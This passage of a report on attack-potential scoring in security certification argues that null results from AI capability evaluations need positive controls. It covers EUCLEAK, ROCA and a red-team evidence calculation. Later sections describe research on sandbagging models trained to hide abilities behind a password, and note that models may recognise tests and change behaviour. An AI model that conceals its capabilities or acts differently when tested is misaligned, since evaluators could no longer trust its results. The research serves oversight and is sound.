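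Breier and Hou chose the factor levels themselves and haven't measured whether other analysts would choose the same ones. Earlier criticism suggests that agreement may be poor. They cite a 2022 paper in which Greiner and colleagues, writing from a supplier's perspective, reported inconsistent results that often failed to reflect reality. Window of opportunity was a particular problem because analysts understood it so differently. Breier and Hou also cite Schröder and Breier, who studied machine-learning models in automated driving and concluded that an attacker's effort cannot be expressed as a single value.

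### From chips to software

Evaluators also apply the smart-card table to software on phones and connected devices, because few other rating methods are accepted. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) lists the problems this causes. Jeremy O'Donoghue chairs the group of attack experts at GlobalPlatform, an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and for the protected areas of phone processors.

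The smart-card rules concentrate on physical attacks, partly because the software on a card is simple. Points for the number of samples mostly reflect devices destroyed in the laboratory, which hardly matters to someone attacking over the internet. Smart cards often share a key, so breaking one can compromise a whole class of them. Phones usually have individual keys, and the serious danger is a remote attack that works on millions of devices, but the rating table has no factor for scale.

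O'Donoghue also objects that the method does not really consider attacks made of several parts, which are common in software. ENISA's security-box rules forbid scoring each step and adding the results, because this would count the same expert and equipment repeatedly. But scoring the whole attack once can hide most of the work. If an expert with a PC finds one flaw in three weeks, identification scores 9 in the smart-card table (3 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment). If the attack needs four such flaws and twelve weeks, the score is only 11, which makes a long chain look almost as easy as one flaw. Adding four separate scores would give 36, but would count the expert and the PC four times.

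GlobalPlatform's group is considering different factors for software. It would separate general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular type of product. It hasn't decided whether a rating should include conditions such as the victim having to open a file, which affect an attack's chance of success more than the effort required.

The group has also sketched three levels of resistance defined by the work an attacker does:

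- Low: basic code analysis, random test inputs and public tools, with limited time and little expertise on the target.
- Medium: more advanced analysis and adapted tools, with significant expertise but still limited time.
- Advanced: deeper analysis and purpose-built tools, with high expertise and significant time.

An evaluator can complete and report the work listed for a level even without finding a flaw. This makes the levels easier to adapt for rating effort than a points table, which can only score a successful attack. "Limited" and "significant" time would still need definitions before two laboratories could apply them consistently.

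### AI tools and the unchanged tables

O'Donoghue lists agentic AI (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) among the things that determine how long a software attack takes, but comments only that it is a "new topic". Agentic AI could also make the expertise factor less reliable. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study with 2025 models had found no statistically significant benefit to participants.

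AI's ability to exploit software flaws has improved quickly compared with the ten-year life of a passport. *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, cites results on CVE-Bench, a set of real critical software flaws. The best agents initially exploited 13% of them, and less than a year later OpenAI reported 90% for a newer model.

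Certifiers are aware of the problem. The International Common Criteria Conference had three sessions with AI or language models in their titles in its 2025 programme (ICCC, 2025) and fourteen in its 2026 programme (ICCC, 2026). Many of the fourteen were about using AI for compliance work or certifying products that contain it. But a panel of certifiers, laboratory staff and industry representatives, ICCC's *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, listed the calculation of attack potential among the things AI is reshaping. Officials from Italy's certification body warned in ICCC's *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026) that attackers can use AI to compare the old and patched versions of a program within minutes and discover new vulnerabilities. Issuing a patch may therefore reduce the effort needed to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

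No certification body appears to have revised a scoring table because of AI agents. ISO/IEC published a new edition of the general method in May 2026, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), but the main changes in its foreword are to terminology and evaluators' tasks. ENISA's February 2025 revisions clarified access to information for smart cards and updated the access factor for security boxes. The smart-card rules do cover a much narrower use of AI, machine learning that extracts keys from power measurements. Germany's certification authority described continuing work on attack potential and minimum tooling for software, including AI-related projects, in ICCC's *Technical Domain Software* (2026).

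An attack's score can fall without any change to the table, as it does when any easy-to-use tool replaces an expert. Suppose an attack needs an expert (6), two months (7) and specialised equipment (4), for 17 points in the general table. If an AI agent lets a proficient attacker do it in a week with the same equipment, the score is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, and a product that could meet AVA_VAN.3 now fails at every level. Evaluators lack a common way to count the agent. A subscription costing a few hundred euros would be standard equipment by price, and the security-box rule would divide its unattended hours by three, but that rule doesn't specify how to count a thousand copies running at once.

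Standards bodies have also begun to rate attacks on AI systems. Eight national bodies supported ISO/IEC 25959, "Application of attack potential to deep learning-based technology", a project approved in 2025. According to ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), the project's editors are developing realistic scenarios, including attacks on language models and agents, and intend to quantify the attack potential each one requires. The scenarios include corrupting a model's training data and reconstructing private data from a model, so the project deals with attackers, not with how thoroughly an evaluator has elicited a capability. The editors may later propose a separate project to test their scores on a sample product.

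## Experiments comparing effort ratings with real attackers and raters

Attack-potential tables rest on convention and expert judgment, so researchers need to test whether attacks with higher scores take more effort and whether different evaluators give the same attack the same score. Much of the evidence comes from related measures: the hours that student attackers reported, times from a cyber defence exercise, and ratings under CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale for the severity of software flaws.

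### Effort in place of time

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposed describing security the way engineers describe a machine's reliability, but with the attacker's effort before a breach in place of the running time before a failure. Security grades at the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", mainly reflected a system's safeguards and how its developers had built it. A higher level might well make breaches rarer, but nobody could use it to work out how much attack the system would withstand.

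Calendar time is a poor measure of effort because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. The attacker's working hours are also an incomplete measure, because offering a bribe takes almost no time and its chance of success depends on its size. Littlewood and colleagues therefore wanted "effort" to cover money, time, skill and experience, much as attack potential does.

E is the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. The security function R(x) = P(E > x) is the probability that the system survives x units of effort. The hazard rate h(x) = f(x)/R(x), where f is the probability density of E, is the rate of breaches per unit of effort at x, given that none has happened yet.

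In the simplest case, the hazard rate is a constant, λ, and the effort to a breach follows an exponential distribution, with R(x) = exp(−λx). If λ is 0.01 per hour, the mean effort to a breach is 100 hours, and the system has a 37% chance of surviving 100 hours and a 14% chance of surviving 200. An attacker who has failed for 100 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started.

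Littlewood and colleagues doubted that real attacks would be so simple. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which would make the hazard rate fall as they run out of good ones. They also learn about the system, which would make the rate rise. The two effects might roughly cancel. Some systems might also survive any amount of effort, in which case the mean effort to a breach is infinite and can't serve as a rating.

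If the rate is constant and attackers are independent and equally able, only their total effort matters, so a hundred people working for an hour each are as dangerous as one person working for a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether this was reasonable and left the question open. It also arises when evaluators run many copies of an AI agent, and McFadyen and colleagues' results on splitting a token budget suggest that the answer depends on the task.

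### Student attackers

Littlewood and colleagues suggested settling such questions by having "tame" attackers attack a real system. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues ran a pilot with Littlewood at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). Final-year computer engineering students spent seven weeks attacking a network of 22 Sun workstations and a file server while other people continued to use it. The attackers had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations but not to the server. They had to report the time they spent, the resources they used and what they gained.

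Twenty-two students came to the briefing, and 13 of them submitted at least one report. They submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. About two-thirds of the methods were standard. All nine students who tried to gain full control of a workstation by restarting it in a maintenance mode succeeded, and seven of them then used this control to take over the server. Six students ran password-guessing software, which worked for four of them.

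Olovsson and colleagues found no clear way to turn these reports into a single measure of effort. Some students counted the time they spent planning, while others counted only time at the keyboard. One run of the password guesser lasted about 24 hours on all 22 workstations but required little work from the student. Some students left a booby-trapped copy of a common command on the system and waited for another user to run it. Several used free software from the internet, so other people had done part of the work. The Common Criteria table settles such questions by assigning points, but the pilot provided no evidence for any particular weighting of a student's hour, a computer's hour and a ready-made tool.

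Times also varied a lot for the same attack. Most students who tried the maintenance-mode restart walked up to a workstation and did it, but at least one had to search through manuals first and took much longer. Mansourzadeh and Somayaji treat an attack as a search through possible methods, which prior knowledge narrows. On this view, the effort an attack takes depends on both the attacker and the system.

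Some students also stopped as soon as they controlled the server, because they saw no point in trying anything else. Prizes did little to motivate most of those who gave their opinion afterwards. Olovsson and colleagues thought that stopping early was probably realistic for this group, but it left them with little data on harder attacks.

The Chalmers group ran further experiments. For *Security Evaluation of a PC Network based on Intrusion Experiments* (1995), undergraduates with little security expertise tried to break into a Novell file server as many times as they could. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, then used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attacker's progress into three phases:

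- **Learning:** The attacker is still finding out how to attack the system and seldom succeeds. A companion article, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in this phase to luck.
- **Standard attacks:** The attacker uses known methods and is much more likely to succeed.
- **Innovative attacks:** The known methods have run out, the attacker has to invent new ones, and the chance of success falls again.

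In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the usual methods of reliability engineering might apply to security. But the exponential distribution holds only within that phase. Over the whole attack, the hazard rate starts low, rises and then falls, so a single constant rate λ can't describe it.

Exponential times are also very spread out. Suppose equally skilled attackers' times follow an exponential distribution with an average of 30 days. One in ten attackers will finish within about three days, and one in ten will need more than 69. The Common Criteria table assigns 4 points to the average time, 1 to the fast attacker's time and 10 to the slow one's, so even a perfect rating of the average would often be wrong for an individual attacker.

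The three phases are a hypothesis that Jonsson and Olovsson drew from their data, so confirming it would take new data. It's also unclear how far the results extend beyond students. Professionals know more standard methods and would probably spend less time learning, so the students' hours can't be used to estimate theirs, though the general pattern might be similar. The results are even harder to extend to products with high certificates, because an attacker may have to start in the innovative phase, where breaches are rare. Littlewood and colleagues had recommended starting with modestly protected systems because only those would produce enough breaches to study.

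Elicitation may go through similar phases, in which evaluators get to know a model, work through the usual prompts and scaffolds, and then have to think of something new. If so, a steady rate of success with the usual methods would be little help in predicting how long it would take to find an unusual one.

### Scores compared with attackers' times

The Chalmers pilot measured effort but had no advance ratings to compare it with. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) compares ratings with effort, using 18 metrics and the times of 34 successful attacks. Each metric turns the CVSS data on a system's flaws into a score for the whole system. The attacks took place during an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants, and the researchers timed them from network traffic, attackers' logs and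 observers' logs.

CVSS data alone did not accurately reflect how long the systems took to compromise. Metrics that used more of the data did better, and those based only on the most severe flaw were less promising than those that counted every flaw. This is compatible with the rule that a system is only as strong as its easiest attack path, because CVSS severity includes the damage a flaw can do, so the most severe flaw need not be the easiest to exploit. Attackers also don't know in advance which flaw is easiest, and a system with many flaws gives them more chances to find one that works.

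The result is a reason for caution about using severity scores to predict effort, but it doesn't directly test attack potential, which uses different factors and excludes damage. The sample also includes only successful attacks. Systems that were still uncompromised when the exercise ended have no time-to-compromise value, and a good effort rating should have ranked them highest.

Red teams, groups of specialists who attack a system on its owner's behalf, are closer to professional attackers than students are. Around 2000, Schudel and Wood worked on using them to measure "adversary work factor". The term comes from cryptography, but a red team's work is mostly human, so it can't be counted in basic operations. *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008), from the red-team program at Sandia, a US national laboratory, has a similar category called "attack-based metrics", which describe the capabilities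 and commitment an attack needs to succeed.

A red team's result depends on how hard the team tried and which adversary it imitated. *Red Team Methodology*, also from Sandia, warns that a team with the skills to imitate an adversary may still not use the full range of that adversary's behavior. Nobody would notice this gap without a model of the adversary and records of what the team did. Sandia's models describe an adversary's knowledge, access, resources, risk tolerance and motivation. AI evaluators could use such a description to check whether they had tried everything a particular misuser would.

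Red teams are also expensive, so there may be only one result per system, and one result gives a very imprecise estimate if break-in times are exponentially distributed. If a team breaks into a system after 100 hours, a 90% confidence interval for the mean time that similar teams would need runs from 33 to about 1,950 hours. If ten independent teams averaged 100 hours, the interval would run from 64 to 184 hours. Ten red teams are hard to pay for, but evaluators can repeat an automated AI attack for much less money.

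### Whether raters agree

A table that predicted effort well would still be of little use if evaluators filled it in differently. Researchers have studied rater consistency in most detail for CVSS. Under version 3.1, a rater chooses a level for each of eight metrics, such as whether the attacker can work over a network.

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS to assess vulnerabilities and had an average of 6.5 years' experience. Each participant rated four of eight cases. The researchers focused on three metrics that experienced users had told them caused arguments. "Attack vector" records where the attacker has to be, "user interaction" records whether a victim has to do something, and "scope" records whether the damage spreads beyond the security boundary of the flawed component.

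The results in the table are approximate. The third column is the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree, calculated from the rounded shares. Finn's coefficient is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by picking ratings at random and 1 when they agree completely.

| Judgment | Raters' answers | Two raters agree | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector, Google Chrome flaw | 70% network, 30% local | 58% | 0.33 |
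| Attack vector, Adobe Acrobat flaw | 60% local, 40% network | 52% | 0.21 |
| User interaction, malicious link | 76% required, 24% none | 64% | 0.25 |
| User interaction, malicious code stored on a website | 58% required, 42% none | 51% | 0.02 |
| Scope, five flaws | 60% unchanged, 40% changed | 52% | 0.04–0.08 |

For another flaw, about 60% of raters chose "network" and nearly 30% chose "adjacent network", yet Finn's coefficient was 0.75. The coefficient treats the levels as equally spaced, so a disagreement between neighbouring levels counts for less. Critics of scoring systems that add up ranks dispute the same kind of assumption.

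Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their earlier cases again. Of these participants, 68% gave at least one case a different severity rating, such as "high" instead of "medium". Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so the raters had not simply become stricter or more lenient as a group.

Experience with CVSS did not measurably affect how often raters chose the officially correct level. People who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% had never read it. Wunder and colleagues also summarise two earlier studies that compared raters with the US National Vulnerability Database. In Holm and Afridi's 2015 study of 384 people, 38% of the ratings differed in severity from the database. In a 2020 study of 73 people, Allodi and colleagues found computer science students less accurate than security students and security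 experts, but the scores of both security groups also varied widely.

Wunder and colleagues chose metrics they expected to cause problems, so their figures probably overstate disagreement on CVSS in general. Their participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often reviewed their scores at work. However, the survey's main analysis left out attack complexity and required privileges because they depend too much on details of the system. These two metrics are among the closest to effort in CVSS, and raters may find them at least as difficult to score as the metrics that were included.

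Agreement among raters does not show that their ratings are correct. For both website flaws in the survey, about 60% of raters chose "unchanged" for scope, although the official guidance implies a changed scope. The official answers are themselves conventions, which nobody in the survey checked against real attacks. One participant admitted choosing "physical" as the attack vector only to get a low score. When raters work backwards from the score they want, similar totals may show only that they started with similar opinions.

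Attack-potential ratings probably vary less than CVSS ratings, at least for smart cards. A CVSS assessment typically takes five minutes, while a smart-card evaluation takes months and a certification body settles disputes. But raters can still disagree. The Common Criteria's own pass-number example has three defensible totals, and Greiner and colleagues reported inconsistent ratings for cars.

If two evaluators agree on each of the five factors 80% of the time, independently of the other factors, they will agree on all five only 33% of the time. Many of these disagreements won't affect the verdict, but some will. The gap between "moderate" and "difficult" access is 6 points, enough by itself to move any attack out of the High band.

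A direct test of attack potential could combine the two kinds of experiment. Several laboratories would score the same attacks from the same descriptions without conferring, and new teams would then carry out the attacks and record what they used. Language models could produce hundreds of extra ratings cheaply, which would help find factors with unclear definitions. But copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, so agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent laboratories.

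## What a rating can say when no attack or capability is found

Common Criteria rules require evaluators to calculate attack potential only for weaknesses they can exploit, so a laboratory that finds no attack on a product has nothing to score. The product passes, and its certificate looks the same regardless of how well the laboratory searched.

The main difficulty in using attack potential to rate elicitation is that AI safety claims often rest on null results. A developer reports that testers tried to get a model to do something dangerous and failed. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to succeed if the model had the capability. An attack-potential score doesn't include that likelihood. Neither does a work factor, which describes the best known attack and not the search for a better one.

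### Rules for the search

Certifiers try to make null results trustworthy by controlling how evaluators search. At AVA_VAN.2, the second of the five levels, the search is "unstructured", and evaluators consider common types of weakness and flaws they know from similar products. At AVA_VAN.3 it is "focused", and evaluators read the developer's documents and follow up anything that worries them, such as an interface so complex that it probably contains mistakes. The two highest levels require a "methodical" search, in which evaluators decide in advance which documents to examine, what to look for and which weaknesses to hypothesise, such as an interface that mishandles malformed input.

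Evaluators also record their steps so that someone else could repeat them. The record makes a careless search easier to spot, but the rules include no estimate of how likely even a careful search is to find a flaw.

The search also has an intended limit. According to Sweden's certification body, FMV, evaluators typically won't recognise a weakness if exploiting it takes very high attack potential. FMV therefore asks them to report residual weaknesses only from the band just above the one they test against. An evaluator working at AVA_VAN.2 reports weaknesses that take Enhanced-Basic potential to exploit, but doesn't consider attacks that take Moderate potential or more. If the report lists no such attacks, that isn't evidence that none exist.

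The smart-card norm of about three person-months for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5 is another control on the search. SOG-IS added a guideline on evaluation time in April 2007, and its 2013 edition has the same figures as ENISA's 2025 version. The three months cover only testing, on the assumption that evaluators have already analysed the design for vulnerabilities. If a developer disputes an estimate and the laboratory has to run more tests, that time is added to the planned workload, so other attacks don't get less attention.

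Three person-months is about 500 hours, but the guidance doesn't say what share of flaws 500 hours should uncover.

The European standard EN 17640, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, published in October 2022, fixes the effort before the evaluation begins. Whoever sets up a certification scheme first assesses the risks in its field and decides how capable an attacker each assurance level should cover. They then choose tasks from the standard's list and set parameters for each one, such as the number of days. Penetration testing, for example, is compulsory only at the highest of the three assurance levels. The standard also describes the skills evaluators need for each task and sets binding rules for reporting results.

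A laboratory that finds nothing can report its evaluators' skills, the tasks they carried out, and the number of days they spent. Like GlobalPlatform's draft levels for software, this describes effort and doesn't require a successful attack. The EU's Code of Practice for AI developers similarly gives 20 business days as an appropriate time for most evaluations.

The standard warns that a fixed-time evaluation is unlikely to be adequate against attackers with Moderate or High potential. To match such attackers, evaluators would probably need systematic access to detailed documentation, and extra days would not make up for missing documents. Similarly, an evaluator who lacks permission to fine-tune a model may not be able to compensate with more hours of prompting.

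### A flaw that survived 80 evaluations

The certification of security chips is an unusually clear test of these rules. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) describes a flaw in chips from Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The chips sign messages with a secret key, and the time taken by one step of the calculation varies slightly with secret numbers. An attacker who opens the device and holds a probe over the chip for a few minutes can record these differences. Working out the key afterwards took Roche about a day. He demonstrated the attack on a smart card and on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites, and found strong signs of the same flaw in two other Infineon products.

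Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years. In that time, the chips and the vulnerable software went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. The workload norm for AVA_VAN.5 was already in place when the first certificate from these evaluations appeared in 2010. One reader wrote in *yubikey side channel attack* (2024), a discussion on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, that the flaw undermines trust in the evaluation process as well as in Infineon.

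The attack's score would probably have been too low for the evaluators to argue that it was too hard to count. Suppose, generously, that finding it took more than four months (6 points in the smart-card table), experts in several fields (7) and specialised equipment (3), and that repeating it takes an expert (4) up to a week (4) with the same equipment (4). The total is 28, and AVA_VAN.5 requires 31. If one expert instead found the attack in just over a month, and a proficient attacker could repeat it within a day, the total would fall to 22, which would also fail AVA_VAN.4.

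The evaluators did not lack access either. Roche notes that laboratories can see the source code during an evaluation, while he had to infer how the software worked from the chip's electromagnetic signals. He worked this out mainly on a card with a similar chip that let him run his own programs.

Roche also had a null result before he succeeded. He worked out part of the design in early 2022, developed an attack in spring 2023, concluded that it didn't work and closed the project that summer. He reopened it in early 2024 and had a working attack by 21 March. A rating of his effort in the summer of 2023 would have accurately described a skilled specialist with good equipment who had worked on the problem, on and off, for more than a year without finding a usable attack, even though the chip was vulnerable.

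As a rough calculation, if each of the 80 evaluations had the same independent chance p of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them missed it is (1 − p)^80, which is below 5% if p is more than about 3.7%. Either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations weren't independent and tended to miss the same things.

The evaluations were probably not independent. About half of the certificates covered successive versions of just 11 chip models, and later evaluators may well have relied on earlier results. Specialists also assumed that the algorithm was safe because nobody had published an attack of this kind on it, according to a 2020 article that Roche quotes. If every laboratory reasoned this way, the eightieth evaluation added little to the first. The evaluations were reproducible in the sense that evaluators kept reaching the same wrong conclusion.

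The case can't show how often evaluations fail. When a laboratory finds a flaw, the developer can fix it before certification, so outsiders mostly hear about flaws that laboratories missed. Roche suspects, but hasn't proved, that every version of Infineon's software is vulnerable, and Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, Germany's certification authority, the BSI, later issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with corrected software.

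### A flaw that a different test revealed

Seven years earlier, researchers had found another flaw in Infineon's certified software by a much simpler route. An RSA key depends on two large primes that nobody else can guess. To save time, the chips generated primes with a special structure, which made the keys far easier to break. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) describes the flaw, which the researchers found at the end of January 2017, reported to Infineon at the start of February and announced on 16 October. Devices with the flaw had held certificates since at least 2012. The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number could be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

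An attacker needs only the public key and some computing time. Breaking a 1,024-bit key cost $40 to $80, and breaking a 2,048-bit key cost $20,000 to $40,000. Breaking the 2,048-bit key takes about 141 years on one processor core, or roughly 2^64 clock cycles. NIST rates a sound key of that length at 112 bits of security.

Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* says that the key generation method dates from 2000 and that Infineon began to use it about ten years later, after what it calls thorough reviews. The BSI certified the software, and nobody discovered the mathematical weakness until after certification.

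Nemec and colleagues had collected a large number of keys from various smart cards for an earlier project, and they noticed that the statistics of some keys were odd. They found the flaw without opening a chip or seeing any source code. If the certification work didn't include a comparable test, more hours of the same work would not have found it.

The researchers also released a free tool that checks whether a key has the flaw. They believe it gives almost no false alarms and misses almost no flawed keys. If they are right, a clean result from this quick check is stronger evidence that a key lacks the flaw than years of certification were.

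Even a good null result applies only to what the researchers tested. Nemec and colleagues looked at how the same software generated elliptic-curve keys, found no problem, and reasonably suggested elliptic curves as one alternative to RSA. Roche later found a flaw in how Infineon's chips signed messages with elliptic-curve keys, which is a separate step from generating them.

### How much a clean result is worth

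These cases suggest that a null result should count for more when the search was more likely to succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) turns this into a calculation for AI safety tests. Its "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about the model. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model gives one to 1 in 2,000. A tester sends 520 prompts, the number in the public test set AdvBench, and gets no harmful answers.

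1. If the model is unsafe, the chance of a clean result is 0.999^520, or 59%.
2. If the model is acceptable, the chance is 0.9995^520, or 77%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. The clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this number.
4. In bits, this is |log₂ 0.77|, or 0.375.

Bits here measure the weight of evidence, not the amount of computation. One bit doubles or halves the odds that the model is unsafe. After 520 clean answers, a tester who had thought the model equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable would lower the estimated chance that it is unsafe from 50% to 44%. The change is small because both kinds of model would usually produce 520 clean answers.

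Kaur then applies the same formula to a campaign in which skilled testers adapt their approach as they go. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 10%, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. This lowers the tester's estimate from 50% to 10%. A fixed test set with the harm rates above would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence.

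The amount of evidence a failed campaign provides depends on the gap between its chances of success against the two kinds of model, not on how often it succeeds. If the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against either kind, its failure provides no evidence about which kind the testers had. If the chances are 90% and 85%, five failures together provide 2.92 bits of evidence, less than one failure of the campaign that separates the models well.

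In Kaur's analysis, finding no harmful answers on a fixed test set is still informative when the harm rate being tested for is relatively high. The same 520 clean prompts provide 3.78 bits of evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. Rarer harms require more prompts. Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, about 46,000 at 0.01% and about 460,000 at 0.001%. The last figure exceeds the 100,000 prompts that Kaur takes as the practical limit. Rescoring the same answers can't raise the ceiling on evidence, because it adds no information about the model.

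Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the testers choose each prompt after seeing the answers to the previous ones. A second trial means starting again with different people or a new random seed, and with no shared notes. By this standard, the 80 evaluations of Infineon's chips count as far fewer than 80 trials.

### Why hours don't convert into evidence

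Kaur's formula is simpler for dangerous-capability tests. If evaluators count only genuine successes, a model without the capability can't succeed, so q₀ is zero and a null result provides −log₂(1 − q₁) bits of evidence. A search with a 50% chance of finding the capability in a model that has it provides 1 bit when it fails, and a search with a 5% chance provides 0.07 bits.

The simplest model of attacker effort from Littlewood and colleagues can be applied to hours of elicitation. If an AI model has the capability and evaluators discover it at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that they have not found it after x hours is exp(−λx). Their failure to find it is therefore 1.44 × λx bits of evidence that the AI model lacks the capability.

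| Discovery rate if the capability exists | Evidence after 100 hours | Evidence after 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per hour | 1.44 bits | 14.4 bits |
| 1 in 10,000 per hour | 0.014 bits | 0.14 bits |
| Zero, because the method can't reveal it | 0 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, evidence is proportional to effort, but the constant of proportionality, λ, can be zero or any positive number. A report that gives only the hours leaves out λ, which matters just as much. Extra hours with one method are also likely to become less productive, so the last column is optimistic.

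A failed search for a capability is evidence that the model lacks it only if someone can show that similar effort usually finds the capability in models that have it.

### Positive controls

Evaluators can estimate q₁ with a positive control, by running their procedure on models known to have the capability and counting how often they find it. If they find it in nine models out of ten, q₁ is around 90% for similar models. Kaur writes that AI developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate, and that nobody can weigh a null result without that rate.

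Smart-card laboratories use samples with known keys, but these are only a partial equivalent because they test whether an attack works once someone has thought of it. To test whether a laboratory would think of the attack, a certifier would have to submit a chip with a hidden flaw and not tell the evaluators.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar blind test of AI models for "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do. One team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared five models. It trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so the researchers could always confirm that the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them behaved oddly in ways meant to cause false alarms. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

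The second team had 160 person-hours for the first round, equal to one person working full-time for the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and considered only one model, a sandbagger, fit for release.

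In the second round, the team had another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models. This time it got two out of five right. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer exposed the sandbagger that the team had previously cleared, but the team ran out of time before trying this on the hacking tasks, where the other sandbagger was deliberately underperforming. The method also worked on those tasks when the researchers tried it after the game.

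| | Time | Fine-tuning allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 160 person-hours | No | 1 of 5 |
| Second round | 80 person-hours | Yes | 2 of 5 |

The method mattered more than the number of hours. Prompting was unreliable. Fine-tuning on one example from the same test consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but fine-tuning on examples from other tests did not.

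Detecting sandbagging was harder than removing it, because fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team couldn't always tell whether a model that improved had been sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to know this, because a higher genuine score is a better lower bound on capability whatever the reason for the earlier score.

Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, five of them from a practice game, are too few to estimate success rates. The table below shows how much a perfect record on positive controls would establish. The second column is the lowest recovery rate consistent with the record at 95% confidence. The third is the evidence a later null result would provide at that rate, if the controls are independent and resemble the model under test.

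| Controls on which elicitation worked | Recovery rate is at least | A null result provides at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 22% | 0.4 bits |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 1.9 bits |
| 30 of 30 | 90% | 3.4 bits |

Success on the two sandbaggers in the final game therefore guarantees only about as much evidence as Kaur's 520 clean prompts provide. Thirty controls would take a lot of work to build, but evaluators could reuse them for later models.

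The harder problem is whether the controls resemble the real case. Taylor and colleagues suspect that abilities locked behind a password are easier to recover than abilities a model hides on its own. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a related criticism, that researchers have been able to unlock earlier controls fairly easily by prompting or further training. If almost any method works on a control, success is little evidence that a particular method is strong. The paper therefore builds its models in stages, first to resist prompting and then to resist training. The ability also has to survive this process, or evaluators would be searching for something that is no longer there.

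*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses two controls. One is an ordinary password-locked model, and the other is trained further so that a missing password changes its internal processing as well as its answers. The researchers assume this makes the ability harder to recover. They don't let their method use the password, since an evaluator who had it wouldn't need elicitation. Instead, they write the beginning of the model's answer, which needs no training and by itself recovers part of the hidden ability.

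Controls that range from easy to hard are more informative than one pass rate. Suppose a procedure recovers the ability in all of thirty easy controls but in only a third of the controls where it is well hidden. Its failure on a new model is then at least 3.4 bits of evidence against an easily unlocked ability, but only about 0.6 bits against a well-hidden one. Even the hard controls may be too easy, though. Kaur points out that a model that recognises a test and changes its behavior can make q₁ look higher on the controls than it is on the model being rated.

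## Composite scores already used on AI systems

AI developers, security firms and researchers have begun to use composite scores to rate how hard a task set for a model is, how serious a safeguard bypass is, how likely an attack on a model's users is, or how much a developer has promised to do when testing. No published score appears to rate the overall effort evaluators put into elicitation.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field of AI security, gives each proposed research project an "effort score", which is the average of seven experts' estimates of how much effort the project would take. Each expert filled in a rubric during an interview of about an hour, with a facilitator who could explain the definitions but not suggest answers. Private scoring keeps raters from copying one another, which would also be useful when rating elicitation effort, but these scores are forecasts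 of work that nobody has done yet.

### The difficulty of a task

A model's success on a hacking challenge means little unless people know how hard the challenge was. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, published in 2025, describes a way to score this from 0 to 10. A rater who knows the solution judges four components:

| Component | What the rater considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How readable, complex and long the code is, and how much of it is open to attack |
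| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many types there are, and how widely their causes are spread through the code |
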